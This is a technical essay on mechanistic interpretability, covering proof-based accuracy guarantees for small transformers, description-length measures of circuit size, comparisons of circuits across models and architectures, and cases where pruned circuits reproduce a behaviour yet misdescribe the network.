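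Every theorem has the form "this network's accuracy is at least $b$". The proof consists of a computation that takes in the weights and returns $b$, and a general argument that $b$ is at most the true accuracy for any weights. Proof length is the number of operations in the computation. Gross and colleagues don't count the general argument because it is much shorter, and they leave the gap between exact and floating-point arithmetic to later work.

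Two proofs require no understanding of the network. One states that accuracy is at least zero, which takes no computation. The other runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies, most of which take far less computation than running every input. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to powers of two.

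| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 0.349 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |

### What shortens each proof

The networks find the maximum in a simple way. The head attends more to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers and the path that bypasses the head hardly matter. The brute-force proof does not use any of these facts.

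The cubic proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average over the numbers it attends to. Take the input 50, 20, 10, 30. The largest number is 50, the final 30 supplies the query, and 20 and 10 are distractors. A mixture of distractors can't push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two can alone. So if the network is right on every input that keeps the 50 and the final 30 but uses only one of the distractors, it is right on the original too. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers, and it assumes the least favorable order for each. It also computes a table for each path through the network once instead of rerunning the network. Together, these changes cut the work by a factor of about 4 million and lower the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points.

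The sub-cubic proof must avoid looping over every combination of three numbers, so it relies on the finding that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the query. Numbers well below the maximum all get little attention, so the proof can treat them as a group and assume that the most harmful member is present. The proof counts inputs with a distractor too close to the maximum as errors, which substantially lowers the accuracy it can guarantee. Ruling out only distractors exactly one below the maximum already makes about 6% of all inputs count as errors.

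The proof also loses accuracy by adding worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose it has to bound $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$ from below without trying every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$. Minimizing the two terms separately is valid, but the minima may occur at different values of $y$. Gross and colleagues instead use

$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f+g]\;\ge\;\min_{y,z}\,[\bar f(y)+g(y,z)]+\min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)-\bar f(y)],$$

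where $\bar f(y)$ is the average of $f$ over $x$. If $f$ barely depends on $x$, the last term is close to zero and little is lost. This averaging step doubles the guaranteed accuracy, from 0.349 to 0.702, at about the same length.

### Unexplained dimensionality

The last column of the table is Gross and colleagues' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers that someone would still have to fill in by observation if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure were right. Brute force treats the network as an unknown table with 64 output scores for each of $64^4$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof needs three tables of 64 by 64 and two of 64 by 4, for a total of 12,800 numbers, or roughly $2^{14}$.

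Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, although most of this trend in the table comes from the difference between brute force and the cubic proof. The relationship is weaker among sub-cubic proofs. For example, replacing the table of attention scores with a rank-one approximation lowers the number of unexplained dimensions to about $2^{12}$ but raises the number of operations to about $2^{22}$, because checking the approximation takes additional operations.

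### Proof as worst-case ablation

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", which gives the unexplained parts of a network whatever values would hurt performance most. If $r$ ranges over all the values that the proof's checks have not ruled out, then

$$b\;\le\;\min_r\,\mathrm{accuracy}(M_r)\;\le\;\mathrm{accuracy}(M),$$

where $M$ is the network and $M_r$ is the network with those values filled in. The difference between the true accuracy and $b$ is therefore a worst-case distortion. It is worst-case only over the unexplained parts, since $b$ is still an average over inputs.

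The guarantee also covers the network's accuracy, not its agreement with the explanation. A proof that a network is right on 60% of inputs doesn't establish what it does on the others. This limitation matters little for networks that are almost always right. The same template also works for other scores.

### Faithfulness at equal length

The explanation fits some of the 151 networks better than others. If attention depended only on a number's size, the matrix of attention scores would have rank one. The ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second largest measures how close it comes, since singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. This ratio averages 620, with a standard deviation of 130 across networks.

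For a given proof strategy, networks closer to rank one get tighter bounds. In the strategy with the clearest trend, a one standard deviation increase in the ratio is associated with an increase of about 2.6 percentage points in the bound as a share of true accuracy. The ratio accounts for 41% of the variance between networks, and for 22% to 42% in versions of the task with more or larger numbers. This is moderate evidence from one kind of network and one measure of faithfulness.

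When all the strategies are pooled, the trend reverses, and more understanding is associated with worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, because the shorter proofs use more understanding but also discard more detail. A low bound is therefore evidence against an explanation only if other proofs of similar length give higher bounds.

### Compounding errors

The main obstacle is noise. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, each of which has a few strong directions plus a remainder with no visible structure. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the four remainders together change the score of one number relative to another by at most 1.85. A step of 1 in the size of a number changes the score by about 7, so the noise is harmless. But finding the figure of 1.85 means multiplying the matrices, which is the work that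 a shorter proof has to avoid. Cheaper methods give much larger limits:

| How the proof limits the error | Limit | In steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them, then use the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Combine the largest singular value of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Combine the largest differences within rows, matrix by matrix | 97 | 14 |
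| Combine the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 | 390 |

With a limit of 97, the proof can't rule out that the network prefers a number that is 13 less than the maximum. With a limit of 2,732, it can't rule anything out, because there are only 64 numbers. Across the 151 networks, switching to the row-difference method for all four matrices lowered the average guaranteed accuracy from 0.675 to 0.316.

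Each limit assumes that the errors in one matrix line up with those in the next in the most damaging way. They mostly don't, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for this. If so, even a complete account of the mechanism would not give a short proof of high accuracy. They suggest settling for arguments about what noise typically does, the approach taken by ARC, which funded their work.

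### Modular addition and permutations

The cubic strategy works well on longer inputs. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy.

Extending the method to other mechanisms has been harder. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers with an MLP block that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into and comes out of the MLP but could confirm what it does only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons approximate an integral:

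$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\bigr]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\bigl(k(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a candidate answer, $k$ is one of a few frequencies, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle under the curve, and its weights set the rectangle's width.

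The number of operations needed to bound this approximation's error grows only linearly with the number of weights. In the main network, the upper bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the frequency, and a bound of 1 would be worthless. The actual error was only 0.03 to 0.05. The bound is loose because it assumes that the curve moves away from each rectangle as steeply as possible, and it ignores errors that cancel between neighboring rectangles. The bound also covers only the MLP's approximation, not the accuracy of the whole network.

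In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that combine two permutations of five objects. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation that incorporates both teams' observations. Their program builds an idealized network from an explanation, checks that network with a single run by using its symmetry, and then bounds how far the real network's outputs can be from the ideal ones.

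This guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. For about half of the networks the guarantee was zero, and inspection showed that many of these networks did depart from the explanation. An earlier explanation, based on sets of related permutations called cosets, gave a guarantee of zero every time.

Wu and colleagues caution that a guarantee of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation, though a high guarantee is strong evidence for one. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic for the coset account. They found the opposite problem with causal interventions, which can appear to confirm a false explanation. The tests that had seemed to support the coset account gave similar results on a network where it can't be true.

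### Language models

For language models, nobody has yet obtained a useful guarantee that covers a whole network and all its inputs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs without writing a new one by hand for each model. It starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations at many layers. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the limit on the error at layer $l$, then

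$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+t_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $t_l$ is the new error it adds. With $K_l=2$ and a new error of 0.01 at each of ten layers, the limit grows to about 10. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories, the bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but say nothing about the whole model.

Other recent work certifies explanations near a particular input. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove a limit on how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can depart from the GPT-2 layer it stands in for, within a region of activations around a sentence and its paraphrases. This compares the explanation with the model directly, unlike a bound on accuracy. Retraining one autoencoder with the proof in mind lowered the limit by about 90%. They can't yet chain the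 layers together, because the region verified at one layer has to contain everything the previous layer can produce, and at layer 6 it was about five times too small. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly certify statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, over a bounded set of changes to an input.

Writing the proofs may now be a smaller problem than their length. Ladner and Althoff used generative AI to formalize their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, but writing proofs faster doesn't help when no short proof exists.

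### Checking time as a measure of length

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures an explanation's simplicity by the computational efficiency of the proof. This has an advantage over counting bits, because "run the network" takes only a few bits to state but is by far the longest proof in the table. False claims also can't help an explanation, because the bound has to be valid whatever explanation the program receives.

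However, the number of operations mainly reflects the work of comparing the network with an explanation of how it works, not the length of that explanation. The general argument, which is the part a person would read, isn't counted, however long it is. The comparison also generally has to involve every weight. The networks that find the largest of four numbers have 8,320 weights, so the sub-cubic proof uses about 250 operations per weight. A wider network that found the maximum in exactly the same way would need a longer proof.

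Proof length also depends on mathematical skill, as the averaging step shows. Like a circuit found by a search, a proof may not be the shortest possible. The number of operations also can't be converted to bits, since a short program can run for a long time. Minimum description length therefore gives no way to weigh checking time against accuracy.

Unexplained dimensionality looks closer to a description length because it counts the numbers someone would have to supply. But it counts every entry in a table as independent, even when the table is the product of much smaller matrices. The cubic proof leaves 12,800 numbers unexplained in a network with 8,320 weights, so by this measure listing the weights would be a shorter explanation.

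## Comparing curves across models and architectures

A wider network requires a longer proof even when its mechanism is the same, and most other measures of explanation length depend similarly on the network. Gao and colleagues found that a sparse network's circuits were about 16 times smaller than a dense one's. This comparison therefore requires assumptions that comparing search methods on one network does not.

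### What has to match

Comparing two networks' curves requires both to perform the same behavior on the same prompts, because a network that can't do the task has no circuit for it. Elimadi (2026) had this problem in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* after training a language model from scratch for such a comparison. On indirect object identification (IOI), the model chose the right name 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.7% for GPT-2 Small. A circuit for that model would explain little more than guessing, so Elimadi started over from the pretrained GPT-2 Small.

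The explanations also need a common code that names model parts of similar size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracted circuits from five language models at two levels of detail, one using attention heads and MLP blocks and the other using single MLP neurons. Google's Gemma-2-2B has 234 heads and blocks but 239,616 neurons. Naming a block takes 8 bits and naming a neuron takes 18, but each MLP block contains 9,216 neurons, so naming only the block leaves far more unexplained. Zeroing a task's circuit of heads and blocks reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing other tasks' circuits did. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. A curve over heads and blocks therefore describes a different kind of explanation from a curve over neurons, even if both measure length in bits.

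Comparing two networks' curves requires a distortion measure with the same zero and unit for both. Task loss is zero when predictions on the task are perfect, while KL divergence is zero when a circuit matches its own network's predictions. Suppose network A has a task loss of 0.02 nats and network B has 0.14. At a target task loss of 0.15, A's circuit can drop most of what makes A accurate, while B's has to keep nearly everything. Task loss is the right choice for measuring how much machinery a given level of performance requires. KL divergence is better for measuring how much machinery explains what each network does.

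Percentages of the full model's logit difference don't have a common unit. With two possible answers, keeping 90% of a logit difference of 6 gives a divergence of 0.0005 nats, while keeping 90% of a difference of 3 gives 0.0022, about four times as much. (Pretraining compute recovered has a similar problem.)

Equal search effort is the hardest condition to check, because the same algorithm can work better on one network than on another. A partial test is to double the search budget for both networks and compare how much their circuits shrink.

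### Matching on pretraining loss

Gao and colleagues compared networks with equal pretraining loss. This rules out one network having smaller circuits just because it is a worse model. For example, a network that had learned only bigram statistics would have tiny circuits, but its pretraining loss would be high.

Equal pretraining loss doesn't guarantee equal ability at any one task, though. If closing quotes make up one token in 200, a gap of 0.2 nats on those tokens changes the average loss by only 0.001. Abilities were uneven across Elimadi's networks, which were seven copies of GPT-2 Small trained further on the same billion tokens in the same order. One trained normally, and six trained adversarially, learning to predict well while an attack repeatedly shifted their input embeddings in a harmful direction. All seven were 99.4% to 99.6% accurate on IOI. Another task was to complete a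 range of years with a later year, scored by the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. The normally trained network scored 0.671, and the adversarially trained one in the main comparison scored 0.442. Elimadi therefore bases the main claim on IOI alone.

Matching models on pretraining loss also doesn't control for training compute, network size, or how easy the network is to search. Starting from the same checkpoint and using the same data controls for more of these, but it isn't possible when the architectures differ.

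### Curves that cross

Elimadi found circuits with EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate how much corrupting each edge would change the output. The circuit consists of the highest-scoring edges, and the values on all other edges come from a prompt with the names swapped. Faithfulness is the rescaled logit difference described earlier, and the network with every edge corrupted scores 0.

| Edges kept (of 32,491) | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
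|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard network is ahead of the adversarially trained network at 512 edges but behind it from 1,000 on. The standard network needs 4,000 edges to reach 90% faithfulness and 16,000 to reach 95%, while the adversarially trained network needs 1,000 and 2,000. Yet with edges on a logarithmic axis, the standard network has the larger area under the curve, 0.87 versus 0.60. All four adversarially trained networks that passed a robustness check also needed fewer edges than the standard network at 90% and 95%, and the same advantage appeared in another pair trained on different text.

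Both networks have the same graph, so their lengths under the subset code are comparable. At 90% faithfulness, the standard network needs 4 times as many edges as the other, but naming them takes only 2.7 times as many bits (17,481 versus 6,436). At 95%, it needs 8 times as many edges but only 3.0 times as many bits, because naming 16,000 edges out of 32,491 takes about two bits per edge.

The ratio also depends heavily on the threshold, because the standard network's curve is nearly flat between 1,000 and 8,000 edges. By the table's rounded values, both networks need 1,000 edges for 87% faithfulness. The standard network needs twice as many edges as the other at 89%, four times as many at 90%, and eight times as many at 91%. Elimadi tested only 16 circuit sizes, so where the table lists 4,000 edges, the true requirement could be anywhere from 2,001 to 4,000.

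The search method may also favor one of the networks. A different scoring method reversed their order, with areas of −0.97 for the standard network and −0.70 for the adversarially trained one, but Elimadi couldn't rule out a bug. Choosing edges so that the circuit stays connected raised the area on IOI by 0.81, three times the gap between the two networks. EAP-IG relies on gradients at altered embeddings, and adversarial training may make a network's responses smoother there. If so, EAP-IG would rank the adversarially trained network's edges more accurately, and part of that network's advantage would come from the search.

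### Areas and thresholds

There is a simple relationship between the area and the thresholds. Suppose faithfulness $F$ rises steadily from 0 at one edge to 1 at all $K$ edges, and let $k(\tau)$ be the number of edges needed to reach faithfulness $\tau$. Integrating by parts gives

$$\int_1^K F\;d\ln k=\ln K-\int_0^1\ln k(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

The area on a logarithmic axis measures the average logarithm of circuit size over all faithfulness thresholds from 0% to 100%, with the 10% threshold counting as much as the 90% threshold. The area and a single threshold can favor different networks only if the curves cross.

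Elimadi's IOI curves start near −1 instead of 0, which gives very small circuits even more influence. With eight edges, faithfulness is −0.23 for the standard network and −0.49 for the other, so both circuits do worse than the network with every edge corrupted. The difference between them still contributes 0.18 to the overall gap of 0.27. Elimadi considers a circuit faithful only at 85% or above, and treats the area as a description of partial recovery, not circuit size.

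The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) uses a linear axis. If $\mathcal C_s$ is the circuit that keeps a share $s$ of the network, and $f$ is its faithfulness, the two scores are

$$\int_0^1 f(\mathcal C_s)\,ds\qquad\text{and}\qquad\int_0^1\bigl|1-f(\mathcal C_s)\bigr|\,ds .$$

Higher values are better for the first formula and lower values for the second. When $f$ never exceeds 1, the two values add up to 1, so both formulas give the same ranking. Applied to Elimadi's IOI curves, the first formula gives about 0.94 for the standard network and 0.96 for the adversarially trained one, the opposite order from the logarithmic area. Circuits of up to 1,000 edges take up two thirds of the logarithmic axis but only 3% of the linear one. On the linear axis, half of the score comes from circuits that keep at least half of the network.

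The area under the curve is a reasonable way to rank search methods when nobody has a particular level of accuracy in mind. For comparing networks, I think it is better to report the explanation sizes at several accuracy thresholds and the point where the curves cross, because a single area hides the choice of how much weight to give each level of accuracy.

### Parameter components and transcoders

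When two methods use different kinds of parts, there may be no obvious way to count them. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their rank-one parameter subcomponents with transcoders by replacing all four MLP blocks of their language model and measuring the increase in loss. A subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, and each MLP block has two of these. An ordinary transcoder feature replaces part of one whole block, while a cross-layer feature can write to several. They therefore counted active parts in three ways:

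1. Active parts per module, where a module is a weight matrix for subcomponents and a layer's encoder for transcoders.
2. Active parts that contribute to rebuilding each MLP block's output.
3. The total number of parameters in the active parts.

The third count can differ a lot from the others. An MLP subcomponent in this model has 3,840 numbers and a feature of an ordinary transcoder has 1,536 (leaving out biases), so ten subcomponents contain as many numbers as 25 features. Under all three counts, the subcomponents gave a lower loss than either kind of transcoder at the same sparsity.

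However, the subcomponents were trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match activations layer by layer, as is standard. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, the subcomponents no longer had the better tradeoff everywhere. With 16 active features per layer, the best transcoders added about 0.23 nats of loss, compared with 0.42 for the subcomponents.

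These transcoders were fragile, though. They can read either the original network's activations or activations that already contain errors from earlier transcoders. Changing the type of input between training and testing greatly increased the loss:

| Method | Added loss, same input type | Added loss, other input type |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | as low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
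| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | as low as 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 |
| Parameter subcomponents | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Transcoders trained together can learn to compensate for each other's errors, so the set works as a whole even though its members don't approximate individual MLP blocks very well. Which method looks better depends on whether distortion is measured only under the training conditions or also under others. I find the broader measurement more informative, since someone explaining one layer would want the explanation to hold when the other layers are intact.

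The three counts all leave out the size of the dictionary, so none of them is a description length. The transcoders used nearly all of their features, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many available. When a transcoder dictionary is eight times larger, naming each active feature takes about three more bits, and sending the dictionary itself takes eight times as many.

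### Neurons and SAE features

Published results appear to disagree about whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give smaller circuits than a network's own neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits contained 226 SAE features on average, or 2,242 neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found no such advantage in Llama 3.1 8B. The two experiments differ in several ways:

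| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Six tasks, including arithmetic and science questions | Making verbs agree with subjects |
| SAEs trained on | Residual stream | Residual stream, attention outputs or MLP outputs |
| Circuit contains | Parts in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts | Parts with the highest average scores, at many circuit sizes |
| Test | Accuracy lost when the circuit is set to zero | Logit difference kept when the rest is set to its mean, and lost when the circuit is |

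The selection rule probably explains much of the tenfold difference in the Gemma experiment. For neurons, the rule selects the top 10% of all 239,616, or about 24,000 per prompt. For SAE features, it selects the top 10% of only those whose activation differs between the original and corrupted prompts, or about 1,100 to 3,100 out of 10,700 to 31,100. The rule therefore makes the feature circuits for single prompts 8 to 22 times smaller than the neuron circuits. Removing either kind of circuit hurt accuracy by similar amounts, but that doesn't show that the task needs all 2,242 neurons. The experiment also didn't test how well the circuits work alone.

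Converting the sizes to bits narrows the gap from a factor of about 10 to about 6.6. The main experiment used 26 SAEs with 16,384 features each, or 425,984 in total. Naming 226 of these features takes about 2,780 bits, and naming 2,242 of the neurons takes about 18,320. The feature figure applies only if the receiver already has the SAEs. Otherwise, the 226 features would have to be sent too. Each feature reads one direction and writes another in a 2,304-dimensional residual stream, so sending them at 8 bits per number would take about 8.3 million bits. All 26 SAEs together contain nearly two billion numbers, about three quarters as many as the model itself.

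The Llama experiment is better evidence about size because it compares whole curves. Its results suggest that two choices led to the earlier, less favorable results for neurons. The first was to treat the MLP block's outputs as the neurons, instead of the activations before the block's last matrix. The nonlinear function acts on each of those activations separately, which makes meaningful quantities more likely to align with individual activations. Using these activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. The second choice was the attribution method. With integrated gradients, which average gradients over several intermediate values, neurons were still somewhat less sparse than SAE features. RelP, which treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers when computing gradients, closed the gap, and about 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness.

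The attribution method matters in the Gemma experiment's models too. EAP-IG and RelP found neuron circuits that shared only 16% of their combined neurons, averaged over five models and six tasks. The Llama experiment also let an SAE circuit include the SAE's reconstruction error as a single node. That node contains a vector of information that the features did not capture, so counting it as one part favors the SAEs.

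A circuit of two hundred neurons can still have complicated wiring. In the Llama study, pruning edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons showed that it took about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. Specifying which edges to keep, out of roughly 500,000 candidates, takes about 360,000 bits. Counting neurons and counting edges could therefore produce curves that give very different impressions of the same network.

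Some SAE features may be copies of neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined two SAEs for one MLP block of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random seed. Only 4.4% of the features closely matched a single neuron, but they accounted for 19% of all activations. Of the features that matched a neuron, 83% reappeared in the second SAE, compared with 1.2% of the others. If most of a dictionary changes with the seed, a circuit's size in that dictionary depends partly on the seed too, so it would be sensible to report sizes from several SAEs trained with different seeds.

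Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) offers evidence for SAE features. In Claude 3 Sonnet, 82% of SAE features had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3, and randomly chosen features were easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. The features came from the residual stream, which combines the output of many layers, so we wouldn't expect most of them to match any single neuron. The interpretability result is stronger evidence, but it concerns how understandable each part is, not how many parts a circuit needs.

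### Circuit size and model size

Larger models tend to have larger circuits for the same task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied four simple tasks in Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each model, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Circuit size increased with model size and fluctuated considerably during training, even when the circuit seemed to carry out the same algorithm.

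*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) provides separate evidence that the algorithm stays the same. Sun and Toneva made variants of each model by altering parts outside its IOI circuit. They tested whether the model's activations were more similar to those of its own variants than to those of another model. Two models score close to 1 if they are indistinguishable on this test. Pairs averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 across families. Similar activations don't prove that two models use the same algorithm, and a few pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high. Still, it seems that a circuit can grow with the model while the algorithm stays much the same, perhaps because larger models spread each step over more heads.

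Dividing circuit size by model size is a poor way to compare models, because adding a million useless edges to a network would make every circuit relatively smaller without simplifying anything. Relative size can also hide large differences in explanation length. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges between heads and blocks, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 1.6 million, counted the same way. A circuit with 1% of the edges takes about 2,600 bits to specify in the smaller model and 129,000 in the larger one.

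Useless edges affect absolute length in bits less than they affect the fraction of the network in the circuit. Doubling the number of edges in the network adds only about one bit to the length for each edge in a small circuit. Length in bits should therefore be the main measure for comparing explanations. The fraction is still worth reporting because it shows how localized a behavior is, but neither measures the complexity of the algorithm.

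### A worked comparison of two architectures

Suppose network A runs its attention and MLP blocks in sequence and has 32,491 edges between heads and blocks, while network B runs them in parallel and has a million edges. A research group wants to know which network has the shorter explanation for how it closes quotation marks.

The group writes 2,000 prompts, using half for the search and half for testing. It first reports each network's own task loss, say 0.05 nats for A and 0.04 for B, to show that both can do the task. It assumes that the receiver has both networks, so explanation length is the number of bits needed to name the edges. Distortion is the KL divergence of the circuit from its own network, in bits per prediction, with everything outside the circuit set to its mean over the same text. Both networks get the same search algorithm and the same number of tuning runs. The results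 might be:

| KL divergence | Edges in A | Bits for A | Edges in B | Bits for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100 | 974 | 80 | 1,200 |
| 0.10 | 400 | 3,105 | 250 | 3,347 |
| 0.03 | 2,000 | 10,832 | 600 | 7,281 |

B's circuits have fewer edges at every level, but A's have shorter descriptions at the first two, because naming an edge takes more bits in a larger network. To summarize curves that cross, the group can use the total $L+N D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, choosing the best circuit for each network at each number of predictions $N$. A has the lower total up to about 60,000 predictions, and B has the lower total beyond that. (This leaves out the entropy of the networks' own outputs, which may differ between A and B.)

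Finally, the group doubles the search budget. If A's circuits all shrink by 30% and B's stay the same size, the crossing point moves to about 71,000 predictions. The group should report both crossing points and warn that a longer search might shrink A's circuits further.

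## Small circuits that reproduce a behavior and misdescribe the model

A longer search can shrink a circuit by finding either a shorter description of what the network does or a new way to get the right answers from the network's parts. The size-loss curve improves equally in both cases. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiments on weight-sparse transformers to try to distinguish the two.

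### Drori's replication

Drori trained four two-layer transformers on two billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense and the other three were sparse, with between 1 in 500 and 1 in 64 of their weights nonzero. The first of three tasks was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. The second was a simplified version of indirect object identification (IOI), in which "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" should continue with "him", the pronoun for the first person mentioned. The third was to end a sentence with a period or a question mark.

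The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse networks had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse networks did, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured size in nodes and didn't give the networks equal numbers of nonzero weights, so these results support the direction of the original result but not the factor of 16. Zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than the mean ablation that Gao's group used, so Drori used zero ablation in all the tests that follow.

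### How the circuits differ from the network

Drori tested whether the search could produce a circuit for a rule the network had no reason to learn. In this altered version of the pronoun task, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". A circuit of about 30 nodes still reached a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability above 0.95 on the nonsense answer. The original task took about 10 nodes.

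Nonsense needs a larger circuit, which is somewhat reassuring, but the choice of nodes could still encode a behavior that the network lacks. If the network had 10,000 nodes, choosing 30 of them would take 291 bits, far more than stating a rule that links two genders to two words. Choosing 10 would take 111 bits, so the search could account for much of the smaller circuit's behavior too. Drori also cites earlier work in which masks alone gave good performance on vision tasks in networks with random weights.

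KL divergence would detect the nonsense circuit. If the full network gives "he" a probability of 0.9 and the circuit gives "is" 0.95, the circuit can give "he" at most 0.05, so the divergence is at least 2.4 nats. The circuits for the real tasks are more worrying because they give the right answers.

One pronoun circuit uses a single attention head. In the full network, this head attends strongly from the end of the prompt to the name. The circuit has no query or key nodes, so it attends equally to all the tokens. It still works because the value nodes it keeps respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Someone reading the circuit would conclude that the head doesn't need to find the name, although finding it is an important part of what the head does.

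Other nodes play different roles in the circuit than in the full network. In one IOI circuit, a node is positive at the end of the prompt only if the first name is female, and it lowers the score of "him". In the full network, the node's value at that position doesn't depend on the first name. A node in a punctuation circuit separates questions from statements, but it doesn't do so in the full network.

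Some circuits also failed on new prompts. The IOI prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so two rules gave the same answers: match the first name's gender, or choose the opposite of the second name's gender. On "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full network was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must have been using the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they implemented only the second rule.

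Switching to KL divergence on the same prompts would barely distinguish these rules, because both match the network there. New prompts would distinguish them better. If a circuit gives the right pronoun a probability of 0.01 where the network gives it 0.81, the divergence is about 3.2 nats, so making 5% of the prompts same-gender would raise the average divergence by about 0.16 nats.

### Normalization and canceling errors

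Before a transformer computes its logits, a normalization layer divides the residual stream by its size. Pruning removes most of what the nodes write, so the stream shrinks and the layer divides what is left by a smaller number. Suppose 100 nodes each write 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the rest of the stream has a size of 100. After normalization, their contribution is about 0.1. A circuit with only five of these nodes writes 0.5, but if the rest of the stream has shrunk to 2, their contribution after normalization is about 0.24, so the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full network does.

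Drori blocked this by making the circuit divide by the size recorded in the full network's run, which would leave only 0.005 in the example. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On IOI, this change helped circuits from a network of width 3,072 generalize to same-gender prompts but made circuits from a network of width 1,024 generalize worse, which Drori found surprising. The result may be partly due to chance, because all 100 runs on a given network shared one set of tuned settings. The scale that Gao and colleagues fit to a circuit's logits could also magnify a weak signal, so freezing the normalization may not be enough.

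In a reply to Drori, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition described another loophole. Ablating many nodes at once can produce almost any result, because the search can pick important nodes whose effects cancel out when they are removed together. This is easy on narrow tasks, as a rough count shows. Twenty nodes that each add between −1 and 1 to a logit have about a million subsets, whose sums cover a range of roughly 10. On one prompt, some subset will come within about 0.00001 of almost any target in that range. With separate targets for two kinds of prompt, such as male and female names, the closest subset still typically misses by only about 0.01. With ten unrelated kinds of prompt, it misses by about 2.5, which leaves little room to match the targets through cancellation.

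The researcher recommends random or adversarial ablation instead. According to the reply, this also removes the need to freeze the normalization. In the example with 100 helpful nodes, an adversary could remove the 95 helpful nodes outside the circuit but keep the nodes that make the residual stream large, so the remaining signal stays small.

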